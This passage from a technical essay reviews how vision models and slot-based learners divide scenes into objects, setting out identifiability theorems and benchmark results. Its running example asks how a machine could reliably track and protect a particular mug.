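The first term shrinks with distance at a rate set by λ, and c is the floor that the probability approaches. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43, so the part of the probability above the floor falls by nearly two thirds with every 5.5 patches. The average probability was 0.69 for the closest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. For the two ends of a wide object, then, the probe gave slightly less than even odds that they belonged to the same object. The probability also fell with distance for CLIP, and with three kinds of probe.

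On ADE20K, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of same-object pairs when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% when it covered 64 or more. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate patches from different objects when those objects belonged to the same class. Comparing raw features gave a gap of only 5 or 6 points, so similar appearance does not fully explain these errors. For small objects in COCO, the gap was about 28 points.

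The probe linked a part to its whole as readily as it linked two patches of the whole. For instance, it linked a mug's handle to the rest of the mug, with no sign that the network treated the handle as a separate object. It also linked the patches of partly hidden objects as well as those of other objects of the same size.

Singal accepts that some fading is expected, because neighbouring patches have similar features anyway, and gives more weight to the floor and the confusion within classes. The value of λ changes with the probe, and Singal does not identify a cause. Adeli and colleagues found that distance affects people too, with participants taking longer to judge two dots on the same object when the dots were further apart.

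Models that combine vision with language are much worse than people at working out which features belong to which object, especially when objects are crowded or look alike, according to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026). In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) eliminated such errors on their tasks by training a model to point to one object at a time, using each object's coordinates. At least some of the errors therefore seem to come from handling many objects at once.

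### The ear or the cat?

If someone marks a cat's ear in a photograph and asks a model to outline the object there, both the ear and the whole cat are reasonable answers. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they tested GPT-4o and other general models of the time in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* They told the model to think of the marked part as a possessive, such as "cat's ear", and to outline the owner. This often worked, but not always.

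To avoid ambiguous cases, the scored test included only images in which SAM produced masks that agreed when prompted at several points on an object. SAM scored 80.1 and GPT-4o scored 59.1. This selection may have raised SAM's score, and it excluded the objects whose extent is hardest to settle.

SAM handles the ambiguity by offering up to three masks per click (small, medium and large) for the user to choose from. SAM 3, a later version, also accepts a word or phrase. A program that chooses automatically may be inconsistent. *Class-agnostic 3D Segmentation by Granularity-Consistent Automatic 2D Mask Tracking* (2025) describes how the same object can be segmented as a whole in one video frame and in pieces in the next. *Relation-Centric Open-Vocabulary 3D Gaussian Segmentation* (2026) uses such disagreements to build a tree of parts and wholes, but its method cannot separate two objects that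 share a mask in every view.

UnSAMv2 replaces the three masks with a slider. Its training program finds masks nested inside one another in unlabelled images and gives each a granularity score

g = 0.1 + 0.9 × (√A − √A_min) / (√A_max − √A_min)

where A is the area of the mask, and A_min and A_max are the areas of the smallest and largest masks in the same nest. Suppose that a mug covers 10,000 pixels, its handle 1,600 and a flower painted on it 400. The square roots are 100, 40 and 20, so the mug gets a score of 1, the handle about 0.33 and the flower 0.1. After training, a user clicks on a point and sets g, and the model outlines something of roughly that rank. Yu and colleagues present this as a new answer to the question of what an object is. They leave the decision to the user, instead of to the model or an annotator.

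Benchmarks can be made more tolerant too. In *Toward Open-World Video Segmentation over Long Horizons*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) count several predicted parts together as one annotated object if at least half of each part lies inside it. On one video benchmark, this raised their own system's score from 26.2 to 55.4, while a rival trained on COCO's annotations rose only from 54.7 to 59.2. Most of the rival's lead had come from dividing scenes at the same level of detail as the annotators. However, when Su and colleagues cut every object their system tracked into eight lasting pieces, one of the tolerant scores hardly changed, so they recommend also reporting how many pieces each object is in.

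This flexibility suits someone editing a photograph, but the woman in the kitchen wants both mugs to stay unbroken, and a machine can check that only if its list of objects has an entry for each mug. The probes don't supply such a list. They score patches in pairs, and the results can be inconsistent. For example, given three patches in a row across a large serving dish, a probe might give 0.6 to each neighbouring pair and 0.44 to the two ends. With a cut-off of one half, the left patch belongs with the middle one and the middle one with the right, but the left does not belong with the right. No division of the picture into separate objects fits all three results.

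A programmer could fix this by joining all patches connected by a chain of links. The dish would then be a single object, but two mugs that touch might also become one. A higher cut-off might separate the mugs but also break up the dish. The network's features are the same at either cut-off, but the choice could determine whether smashing the grandmother's mug destroys an object or only damages part of one.

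## When do the data determine the objects?

How a slot-based model divides a scene depends on its decoder and number of slots. Whether a probe treats two patches as one object depends on a chosen cut-off. Since 2023, several groups have proved theorems about when the images alone determine a single division.

Images alone can never do this, since a learner can always store mixtures such as the sum and difference of a mug's height and a lamp's brightness. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, put the argument in general form. Let f be the true generator, z the true latent variables and v any invertible function. A learner can store ẑ = v⁻¹(z) and use the decoder f̂(ẑ) = f(v(ẑ)). Then

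f̂(ẑ) = f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z) = x

so every image comes out right, however badly v mixes the objects.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it doesn't help to assume the latent variables are statistically independent. Suppose the mug's height and the lamp's brightness vary independently, and each follows the same bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. If a learner rotates the cloud by 45 degrees, each new axis is a mixture of height and brightness, but the values along the two axes are still independent and follow the same bell curve. A team led by Francesco Locatello proved a similar result in 2019 for the unsupervised methods of the time.

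Theorists therefore have to add assumptions about either the generator or the distribution of the latent variables. Most theorems about slots rely on assumptions about the generator.

### One object per pixel

Brady and colleagues proved the first such theorem for objects in 2023. They assume that the generator is smooth and invertible, so that each image comes from exactly one setting of the latent variables. They assume almost nothing about which scenes are common. A coffee cup and a table can therefore count as separate objects even though a cup makes a table more likely.

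Their first condition on the generator is compositionality, which means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. Let I_k(z) be the set of pixels that change when slot k changes slightly:

I_k(z) = {n : ∂fₙ/∂z_k ≠ 0}

Compositionality requires that I_k(z) and I_j(z) never overlap for different slots k and j. The sets can differ from scene to scene, since a mug covers different pixels when it moves.

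This condition still allows a single slot to generate two objects, such as a mug and a banknote. Brady and colleagues therefore add irreducibility, which requires the parts of an object to share information. The table illustrates this with a scene of six pixels, with latent variables a and b for the mug and c and d for the banknote. It shows the generator's Jacobian, which records how fast each pixel changes with each latent variable.

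| Pixel | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The generator is compositional here, because no row has entries for both objects. The rank of a set of rows is the number of independent directions among them, or roughly the number of latent variables it takes to draw those pixels. An object is irreducible if, however one divides its pixels into two groups S₁ and S₂,

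rank(S₁) + rank(S₂) > rank(S₁ ∪ S₂)

The mug's three rows have rank 2. Separating pixel 1 from pixels 2 and 3 gives parts with ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3, and the other two ways of dividing the mug also give a total of 3. Drawing the parts separately takes more information than drawing them together, so the mug is irreducible.

Without pixel 3, the mug would count as two objects under this definition, because pixels 1 and 2 would have rank 1 each and rank 2 together. The same would be true if their rows were (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both latent variables would then affect both pixels, but the pixels would still share no information.

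### Why only one division fits

Suppose that the true generator is compositional and irreducible. Then, by the theorem, any smooth, invertible model achieves slot identifiability if it has a compositional decoder and the same number and size of slots as the generator. This means that each of the model's slots holds all the information about exactly one true object.

The proof works by counting latent variables. A learned decoder that reproduces the images needs as many latent variables for any set of pixels as the true generator does. In the six-pixel scene, the learner has two slots with two latent variables each, four in all. Suppose one slot draws pixels 1 and 4 and the other draws the rest. Pixels 1 and 4 need two variables, pixels 2 and 3 need another two, and so do pixels 5 and 6. This split therefore needs six variables, but the learner has only four.

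Any other mixture fails in the same way. The mug and the banknote each need two numbers when they stay whole, which uses up all four. Splitting an irreducible object between slots always raises the total it needs, so each object has to go whole into one slot, and a slot of two numbers has room for only one object. Because everything is smooth, the matching between learned and true slots also cannot jump as one scene gradually changes into another.

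This argument depends on irreducibility. If pixels 3 and 6 were missing, one slot could draw pixels 1 and 4 and the other could draw pixels 2 and 5, and each would need exactly two numbers. The learner would then combine half of the mug with half of the banknote and still get every image right.

The limit on capacity is just as essential. With eight numbers instead of four, the learner would have room to divide the objects. Brady and colleagues point out that the most successful object-centric models often have more latent capacity than the scenes require, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

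### Testing the theorem on trained models

To use the theorem in training, Brady and colleagues needed a measure of how far a decoder is from being compositional. Their compositional contrast adds up, over every pixel and every pair of slots, the product of the two slots' effects on that pixel:

C(f̂, ẑ) = Σₙ Σ_{k<j} ‖∂f̂ₙ/∂ẑ_k‖ · ‖∂f̂ₙ/∂ẑ_j‖

If two slots affect a pixel with strengths 3 and 0.5, that pixel adds their product, 1.5, to the contrast, while a pixel affected by only one slot adds nothing. The contrast is zero exactly when the decoder is compositional, and a second theorem shows that a model with zero reconstruction error and zero contrast has identified the slots.

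They score trained models with the slot identifiability score (SIS). For each true slot, they measure how well the matching learned slot predicts it, using R², which is 1 for perfect prediction. Then they subtract the highest R² that the learned slot achieves for any other true slot. A learned slot that predicts the mug with an R² of 0.95 and the banknote with an R² of 0.30 would get 0.65. The SIS is the average of these differences over slots.

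Their first experiment used artificial data that satisfied the assumptions. Each true slot had three numbers, which a small network turned into 20 observed values that no other slot affected. They trained 180 models with two, three or five slots, six weights on the contrast and ten random starts for each combination. Models with both low reconstruction error and low contrast had a high SIS, and those that did not reach low contrast had a lower SIS. The results were similar when the true slots were statistically dependent.

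Brady and colleagues then trained MONet, Slot Attention and a simple additive autoencoder, which decodes each slot separately and adds up the results, on pictures of two to four flat shapes. Again, models with lower error and lower contrast tended to have a higher SIS, although none was trained to lower the contrast. They suggest that the models' designs may keep the contrast low implicitly, but leave this for others to explain.

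Each slot in these models had 16 numbers to describe an object with only five properties. Some of the spare capacity held information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored when it drew the picture. A model can therefore produce masks that separate the objects correctly even when its slots mix information about them. A program that reads the mug's slot to check on the mug might also get information about the banknote.

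Larger models are hard to train directly on the contrast because the contrast depends on the decoder's derivatives. Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* that a network of only 500,000 parameters would need at least 125 gigabytes of graphics memory for this.

The more serious difficulty is that real scenes violate the assumptions. When the kettle reflects the mug, the pixels in the reflection depend on both objects. Pixels along the edge of the woman's hand depend on both the hand and the mug behind it. Brady and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

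### Adding up pictures of objects

The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues lets objects share pixels, provided that their contributions add up. The generator has the form

f(z) = f⁽¹⁾(z₁) + f⁽²⁾(z₂) + … + f⁽ᴷ⁾(z_K)

where each function draws a picture of one object. A smooth compositional generator is always additive, but an additive generator need not be compositional.

Additivity alone does not determine how a scene divides into objects. Suppose one pixel has the value a and another has the value b, where a and b belong to different objects. A learner could instead represent these values with s and t, where a = s + t and b = s − t. Each pixel is still the sum of a part that depends on s and a part that depends on t, so the learner's decoder is also additive.

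Curved functions make such mixing harder. If the first pixel is a², it becomes

(s + t)² = s² + 2st + t²

and the term 2st is not a sum of separate parts. But curvature can cancel out. If a single pixel is a² + b², it becomes 2s² + 2t², which is additive again. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore assume what they call sufficient nonlinearity. The first and second derivatives of the object pictures have to be linearly independent across the pixels, so that one object's curvature cannot cancel another's. Under this condition, a learner with an additive decoder and perfect reconstruction recovers the true slots, up to reordering and recoding within each slot.

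One example is a scene with two balls, each with a horizontal and a vertical position. The learner has to separate the balls but may describe each ball's position along axes other than horizontal and vertical. In simulations, models with additive decoders separated the latent variables, while a model with an unrestricted decoder failed.

Occlusion remains a problem. When the woman's hand covers part of the mug, those pixels show only the hand, so adding a picture of the mug to a picture of the hand would give the wrong colours. Slot Attention's standard decoder handles this with masks that compete at each pixel. Each mask depends on all the slots, so the decoder is not additive. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore present their theorem as only an approximation to such models.

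### Interactions within and between objects

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) look for a more general condition that covers both earlier theorems. They start from the principle that parts of the same concept have more complex interactions than parts of different concepts. For example, a car can change position without altering the street around it, but its front half can't move without its back half.

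They measure complexity with derivatives. Let zᵢ and zⱼ be single latent variables from two groups, and let D stand for a partial derivative.

- The groups have no interaction, or order 0, if no pixel depends on both. For every pixel n, (Dᵢfₙ)(Dⱼfₙ) = 0.
- They have at most first-order interaction if both can affect a pixel but neither changes the other's effect on it, so that DᵢDⱼf = 0.
- They have at most second-order interaction if each can change the other's effect, but no latent variable alters how strongly it does so. For every k, DᵢDⱼD_kf = 0.

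Suppose a is the strength of a lamp and b is the paleness of a mug. If a pixel's value is a + b, the interaction is first-order. If the value is ab, the interaction is second-order, because a brighter lamp makes a change in paleness more visible. If the value is a²b, the interaction is third-order.

Interaction asymmetry of order n holds if different slots have at most nth-order interaction, while the two parts of a slot have interaction of order n + 1 however the slot is split. This must remain true whichever axes are used to describe the slot's contents. Otherwise an object could count as one thing or two depending on the axes chosen.

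With n = 0, the condition is equivalent to the compositionality and irreducibility of the 2023 theorem. With n = 1, different slots combine additively. The assumptions of Lachapelle and colleagues imply the condition in this case, and Brady and colleagues conjecture that their condition is weaker. With n = 2, the generator can also multiply a number from one slot by a number from another, which neither earlier theorem allowed. Brady and colleagues prove identifiability for all three cases, with an additional independence condition on the derivatives, and conjecture that identifiability also holds for higher orders.

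The reasoning resembles the capacity argument. If a learner divided one object between two slots, reproducing the images would require an interaction of order n + 1 between those slots, which a decoder limited to order n cannot produce.

High-order derivatives take too much computation for real images, so Brady and colleagues tested an approximation. They used a Transformer decoder, which computes each pixel from a weighted mix of information from the slots. One penalty was meant to keep each pixel from depending on more than one slot, and another to keep the model from using more latent capacity than it needed. They tried the method on Sprites, which has flat shapes that rarely overlap, and on CLEVR6, which has rendered solids with shadows and reflections.

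The table gives two scores out of 100, averaged over three runs. For the object score, Brady and colleagues assign each pixel to the slot that affects it most, then use the adjusted Rand index to compare this grouping with the true objects. The separation score is the share of the total effect on a pixel that comes from its most influential slot. It reaches 100 when only one slot affects each pixel.

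| Encoder and decoder | Penalties | Sprites, object | Sprites, separation | CLEVR6, object | CLEVR6, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, separate decoding | none | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, Transformer | none | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer, Transformer | none | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, Transformer | interaction | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
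| Transformer, Transformer | capacity | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, Transformer | both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

With both penalties, a model without Slot Attention separated the objects about as well as one with it. Most of the separation came from the capacity penalty. Adding the interaction penalty improved the separation scores by only two to four points, and using it alone made the object score on CLEVR6 much worse. Brady and colleagues found that limiting capacity can reduce interactions by itself, which may be why the interaction penalty added so little.

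The model that decoded each object separately had the highest separation score on CLEVR6, but it failed to draw the reflections between objects. Some pixels in such scenes depend on two objects, so a perfect separation score would be a bad sign.

### How much overlap is too much?

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) brings these theorems into one framework and adds two conditions that allow more overlap. Under the first, called mutual non-inclusion, latent variables from different objects may affect the same pixels as long as each also affects some pixels that the other does not. This condition can hold with partial occlusion, shadows and reflections, but it fails if the mug is visible only as a reflection in the kettle, because every pixel the mug affects then also depends on the kettle. The theorem also requires the learned decoder's Jacobian to have no more non-zero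 entries than the true decoder's.

The other condition is a sparsity gap, which means that the Jacobian must have strictly fewer non-zero entries when the scene is described in terms of the true objects than under any description that mixes them. Suppose that two objects have one latent variable each, and that each variable affects ten pixels, four of which are shared. The true description has 20 non-zero entries. A learner could replace one variable with a mixture whose effects on all four shared pixels cancel out. The mixture would still affect the six other pixels of each object, which makes 12, and the unmixed variable would affect ten. The total would be 22, so the true description is sparser.

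If the objects shared six pixels, the mixture would affect only 4 + 4 = 8 pixels and the total could fall to 18. The guarantee therefore holds as long as the objects share fewer than half their pixels. Matthes and colleagues give no such simple threshold for objects with several latent variables.

Nobody can train a network on the sparsity gap directly, because it involves comparing all possible descriptions. Matthes and colleagues tried the compositional contrast as a substitute, on artificial data with different amounts of overlap. It worked reliably when the overlap was small, but training got stuck on a poor solution more often as the overlap grew. In crowded scenes, a trained model may therefore fail to find the objects even if the data determine them in principle.

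The framework of Matthes and colleagues also removes a restriction that matters for ordinary models. The earlier proofs require each image to have a single latent description, but swapping the contents of two slots, such as one describing the left-hand mug and one describing the right-hand mug, usually leaves the image unchanged. The framework allows for such swaps, provided that small changes in the latent variables always change the image and that some topological conditions hold.

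The other restriction concerns the number of slots. If a learner has fewer slots than there are objects but still has enough capacity, the theorems guarantee that it groups whole objects together without splitting any. A model with seven slots would therefore keep each object whole in a photograph of twenty things if the theorems' conditions held, but no photograph is known to meet them.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee. For any two sets of observed variables, such as two regions of an image, the true latent variables behind one set are not functions of the learned variables that belong only to the other. This separates what is specific to each region, even when both depend on the same lamp. But the guarantee applies to any pair of regions, so it does not identify which regions are objects.

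### Scenes the model has never seen

A model that has identified its slots on the training images may still fail on a new combination of familiar objects. In the two-ball example, Lachapelle and colleagues suppose that the training images never show both balls high up. They prove that an additive decoder can still draw both balls high up, because it has learned to draw each one there separately and can add the two pictures.

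The 2024 paper extends this to generators with second-order interactions. Brady and colleagues show that the interacting part of such a generator is a polynomial of limited degree. A polynomial's values over a small region determine it everywhere, so the training scenes also determine how the objects will combine in unfamiliar scenes.

These results concern the decoder, but a model also has to infer the slots from a new image. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) examine this step in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* Restricting a decoder is fairly easy because the restriction takes the same form for every scene. The matching restriction on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible images, including those the model has never seen. They prove that when an image has far more pixels than latent variables, the encoder's derivatives at a given image can be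 almost anything, so there is no general pattern to build into the encoder.

They tested this on realistic rendered scenes with one or two animals, drawn from 32 kinds, against one of ten backgrounds. All the models labelled nearly every scene correctly when the combinations had appeared in training. When an animal appeared against a background it had not been paired with in training, encoders trained with labels got almost every scene wrong, and those trained without labels got 7.9% right. With new combinations of animal and texture, accuracy was between 53% and 65%. With new pairs of animals, it was at least 95.9%. The animals in these pairs never overlapped, so each pixel depended on at most one animal, as the 2023 theorem requires.

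Brady and colleagues improved the results on new backgrounds in two ways. They recombined slots from different training images, used the decoder to generate images of the new scenes, and trained the encoder on these images. They also adjusted the slots for each new image until the decoder reproduced it. Encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, pretrained on very large image collections, did much better on new combinations without either method. The theory therefore does not rule out learning to recognise new combinations with an encoder alone, but it suggests that this takes far more data. The scenes were simple, and the theorem covers only generators of the kind in *Interaction Asymmetry*.

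### Assumptions about the latent variables

The other route is to restrict how the latent variables are distributed and leave the generator freer. Kori and colleagues do this by changing Slot Attention so that each slot is a bell-shaped cluster with a centre, a spread and a weight. For each image, the model alternates between assigning patches to clusters in proportion to how well they fit and updating the clusters. A slot whose weight falls close to zero can be dropped, so the number of slots can vary between images. Averaging the distributions for all images in the dataset gives one large mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

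The theorem assumes that the slots follow such a mixture and that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning it is made of flat pieces joined together, as many ordinary neural networks are. The decoder must also be close to invertible in a technical sense. If a learner bent the space of slots, the clusters would no longer be bell-shaped. So if two models fit the same images perfectly, their slots can differ only in their order and in how the space as a whole is stretched, rotated or shifted.

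This is a stricter match than slot identifiability, which allows any smooth, reversible recoding within a slot. But it depends on the bell-shaped mixture being a correct assumption, and Kori and colleagues do not study scenes where objects hide one another.

The first test of the method used points in a plane that came from five clusters, with three clusters in each example. The model recovered the same arrangement in all five runs, apart from rotations, shifts, flips and skews. For images, the researchers trained several models from different random starts, matched the order of their slots, fitted an affine map, and then measured how closely the slots agreed between runs. The score is a correlation, so 1 would mean perfect agreement.

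| Method | CLEVR | ObjectsRoom |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, additive decoder | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Slot Attention, other decoder | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Probabilistic slot attention, additive decoder | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Probabilistic slot attention, other decoder | 0.56 | 0.44 |

On CLEVR, the assumption about clusters raised the less restricted decoder's score just enough to match that of ordinary Slot Attention with an additive decoder. On ObjectsRoom, it did not improve that decoder's score. On both datasets, the model scored best when it combined the two kinds of assumption. Even then, agreement was well below 1, so separate runs on the same simple scenes still produced noticeably different slots. Agreement between runs is also a limited test, because two models could produce the same division even if no person would choose it.

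A similar method can separate attributes such as colour, shape and size inside a slot. In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) take the objects as given and ask when a learner can do this. They assume that each attribute forms its own mixture of bell-shaped clusters, one for each value, and that the slot is the sum of its attributes' contributions. Their theorem excludes cases in which one attribute has as many values as two others multiplied together, such as six colours, three shapes and two sizes, presumably because six clusters could represent either one attribute with six values or two attributes with three and two.

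The range of values the latent variables can take can also help. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) considers latent variables in general and assumes that the generator preserves angles at small scales. The learner can then recover the variables up to the rigid symmetries of that range. If the mug's height and the lamp's brightness range over a square, the learner could still swap them or reverse their direction, but a 45-degree rotation is ruled out because it doesn't map the square onto itself. The same rotation would be possible if they ranged over a disc.

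Some theorems use richer data instead of stronger assumptions about single images. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) relies on knowing which latent variables affect each action's outcome. In *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities*, Kori, Toni and Glocker handle objects that hide one another by combining slots from several views of a scene, and they give a guarantee of identifiability. In the kitchen, a second camera behind the woman could show the part of the mug that her hand covers.

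## If the objects are identifiable, are they the ones people mean?

The theorems give conditions under which a model recovers the true slots, but those slots are true only because a theorist wrote them into the assumed generator. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that researchers have usually tested object-centric models on artificial scenes, because these come with a list of each object's position and colour to check the slots against. A model that passes has found the objects that the programmer put in. A photograph of a kitchen has no such list, so anyone who applies the theorems to it has to assume one.

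### Two objects or four?

An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. Two trays each hold a cup and a saucer. The cups weigh a and c, the saucers weigh b and d, and all four weights vary freely within some range. Each item has two gauges, one showing its weight and the other showing the exponential of its weight. A scale under each tray shows the total. The data are ten readings:

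- left tray: a, eᵃ, b, eᵇ, a + b
- right tray: c, eᶜ, d, eᵈ, c + d

Suppose first that no two objects can affect the same reading, which is the order-0 condition of the 2023 theorem. The left-hand cup and saucer both affect a + b, so they must belong to one object, and nothing links the two trays. That gives two objects, {a, b} and {c, d}.

The theorem also requires each object to be irreducible. The five left-hand readings have rank 2, so if they split into independent groups, the groups' ranks would add up to 2. Such a split would have to keep the cup's two gauges together and the saucer's two gauges together. But the total depends on both weights, so the ranks add up to 3 instead of 2, whether the total joins one of these groups or forms its own. The tray is therefore irreducible.

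The order-1 condition lets objects share a reading if their contributions add. Every reading is a sum of separate contributions from the four weights, so each weight can be an object. The trays no longer qualify, because each one splits into two parts whose contributions only add.

The side conditions hold here too. Brady and colleagues require a slot with only one number to have a second-order interaction with itself. The exponential gauges meet this requirement because the second derivative of eᵃ is never zero. The first and second derivatives for the four weights form eight linearly independent columns across the ten readings. In both cases the generator is smooth and invertible, since four of the gauges show the weights directly.

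Both theorems therefore apply to the same data but guarantee different answers. A learner with two slots of two numbers each and no shared readings will find the trays, while one with four slots of one number each and an additive decoder will find the cups and saucers. Both reproduce every reading perfectly, so more data would not help to choose between them. If the additive learner has only two slots, it may even put both cups in one slot and both saucers in the other.

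Researchers usually set the number of slots to the largest number of objects in a scene plus one for the background, as in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). To do this, someone must already have decided how to count the objects.

Matthes and colleagues describe objects as clusters in a graph. Each latent variable is a point, and a line joins two variables if they interact in a way that the chosen criterion forbids between objects. If the criterion forbids shared readings, lines join a to b and c to d, leaving two clusters. If it forbids only non-additive interactions, no lines join the weights, leaving four clusters. The two criteria that Matthes and colleagues add also give four clusters. Under the sparsity criterion, for example, the Jacobian has 12 non-zero entries when it describes the four weights separately and at least 13 when it describes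 any mixture of them.

Matthes and colleagues say that this kind of independence, unlike statistical independence, has no universal definition. The right number of objects depends on the purpose, as it does with Frege's pack of cards. Philosophers dispute which objects really exist, but the readings would be the same whichever view is correct.

### Which slot holds the mug?

Even when a model divides the scene correctly, the theorems don't determine the order of its slots. If the woman in the kitchen wants a machine to protect her grandmother's mug, the machine needs a pointer to the slot that describes the mug.

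In the 2023 theorem, the same reordering of slots holds for every scene, so someone could find the mug's slot once and keep using it. Ordinary slot models have interchangeable slots, so the mug may be in slot 3 for one image and slot 5 for the next. To score such models, Brady and colleagues had to match slots to objects separately for each image, using the objects' true properties. The planning model in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* reduces the problem by starting each new image's slots from the previous image's slots. This helps keep the mug in the same slot, but someone still has to identify that slot first.

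Identifying the slots that matter usually takes extra information. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) looks for the slots relevant to controlling an agent by training probes to predict the agent's actions from single slots. One slot held most of the useful information when the model had up to eight slots. With more than eight, the information was spread over two closely linked slots, and joining them improved performance. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) sets a maximum number of slots and uses separate variables to indicate which ones hold objects. Its model learns from task labels, so the task can influence what the model counts as an object.

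### Carrying a value through an unknown recoding

Suppose the pointer is correct. Let z be the mug's true properties and u(z) the value the woman gives to the mug's being in that state. The learned slot contains ẑ = h(z), where h is an unknown invertible recoding. The machine should therefore evaluate

u(h⁻¹(ẑ))

which means undoing the recoding and then applying her values. This has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, with h⁻¹ as the translation φ.

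For example, let x be the mug's distance from the edge of the counter in centimetres, and suppose the woman wants it to be at least 5. The model might store ẑ = e^(−x/10) instead. A distance of 5 then becomes about 0.61, so she wants ẑ to be at most 0.61. A program that mistook ẑ for the distance and tried to increase it would push the mug towards the edge. The mistake can't be detected from the images, because the learned decoder draws the same picture from 0.61 that the true generator draws from 5. In a slot with several numbers, h can also mix distance with colour or size, and the theorem allows a different h for each object.

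Labels can help match a model's variables to the concepts people use. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, study how many labelled examples this takes when each example gives the values of all the concepts. They start with variables that a model has already recovered, except that the variables may be in a different order and each may be recoded separately.

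For each concept, they fit a regression on all the learned variables, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of irrelevant variables towards zero. They then choose the one-to-one matching with the largest coefficients overall. They also use this regression to estimate the recoding. For their linear method, they prove that the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, provided the variables are not too strongly correlated.

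The next table gives results for three models designed to recover causal variables. The matching errors are for the linear method. The R² columns show how well a neural network predicted each concept from its matched variable, where 1 is perfect. The network usually predicted the concepts better than the linear method but took about 100 times as much computing time.

| Model and data | Wrong matches, 20 labels | Wrong matches, 100 labels | R², 100 labels | R², 10,000 labels |
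|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, synthetic series | 0% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| iVAE, synthetic series | 41% | 20% | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| CITRIS-VAE, rendered images | 34% | 3% | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| iVAE, rendered images | 24% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.74 |

A hundred labels were often enough to find the right variable, but its content was harder to recover. For iVAE on the synthetic series, a hundred times more labels hardly improved the predictions, probably because the matched variable did not contain the missing information, and labels can only help interpret what a slot already contains.

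The labels also determine h only where there are examples, unless h has a simple form. If every labelled picture shows the mug between 10 and 50 centimetres from the edge, we can learn little from them about how the model represents a distance of 2 centimetres, where the woman most needs a warning.

The main theory in Fokkema and colleagues also assumes that the human concepts already match the true variables, up to reordering and recoding, but this is in doubt for objects. An extension allows a concept to depend on a group of variables, which would help with the trays. With labels for a whole tray, the machine could combine the cup's slot with the saucer's. With labels for a cup, it could extract the cup's weight from the tray's slot, which contains all the information about that weight. So a model can count objects differently from a person without losing anything the person cares about.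 But the machine then depends on the labels to identify which unit matters, and a program that counts slots would still get the wrong number.

### Slots that hold traces of other objects

All of this assumes that the mug's slot depends on the mug alone. The theorems guarantee this only under conditions that real scenes often break, for example through reflections and occlusion. According to Matthes and colleagues, the order-0 condition rules out transparency, and the order-1 condition allows a semi-transparent object only if it doesn't bend light and the colours mix exactly by addition.

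A theorist might relax the criterion to allow for such effects, but in the tray example, relaxing it from order 0 to order 1 changed the number of objects from two to four. Relaxing it to accommodate a glass of water could therefore also change which things count as objects.

These theorems give no limit on how far the learned slots may be from the true ones when the conditions fail. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the error when an assumption about statistical independence between parts of the data is wrong, but the result does not cover slots.

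Spare capacity causes trouble even in simple scenes. In the experiment by Brady and colleagues, slots in all three kinds of model contained traces of other objects, even when they described their own objects well. Models whose decoders kept the objects more separate leaked somewhat less, but the link was weak, and Brady and colleagues suggest that the capacity itself must be limited. The right limit is hard to set because the true number of latent variables is usually unknown. In later work, Brady and colleagues also describe extra capacity as important for larger models.

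If the mug's slot also depends on the woman, no function h of the mug alone describes what the slot contains. Training a program on labels could then make this problem worse. Suppose the woman appears in every training picture where the mug is safe. A program trained to predict from the slot whether the mug is safe might rely on the slot's information about her, and report that the mug is safe whenever she is nearby. Fokkema and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a model trained on photographs from Switzerland learns to associate "cow" with mountains.

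### Criteria chosen to fit human intuitions

A defender of the theorems can reply that their criteria are not arbitrary. Brady and colleagues introduced irreducibility to stop one slot from drawing what people would regard as separate objects. They also relate their definition to Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group what they see. Parts of an object that share a position move together, and parts that share a colour or texture look alike. People tend to group things in both cases. Brady and colleagues began the later theory in a similar way, by asking why people recognise an apple and a dog as different concepts.

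This gives some reason to expect agreement in clear cases, such as a dog on a lawn. But both criteria in the tray example have this kind of support, and they still give different results. Brady and colleagues also doubt that interaction asymmetry covers every concept. An object's horizontal position may affect the image too simply to satisfy the condition, and it isn't clear how the condition could apply to an abstract concept such as democracy.

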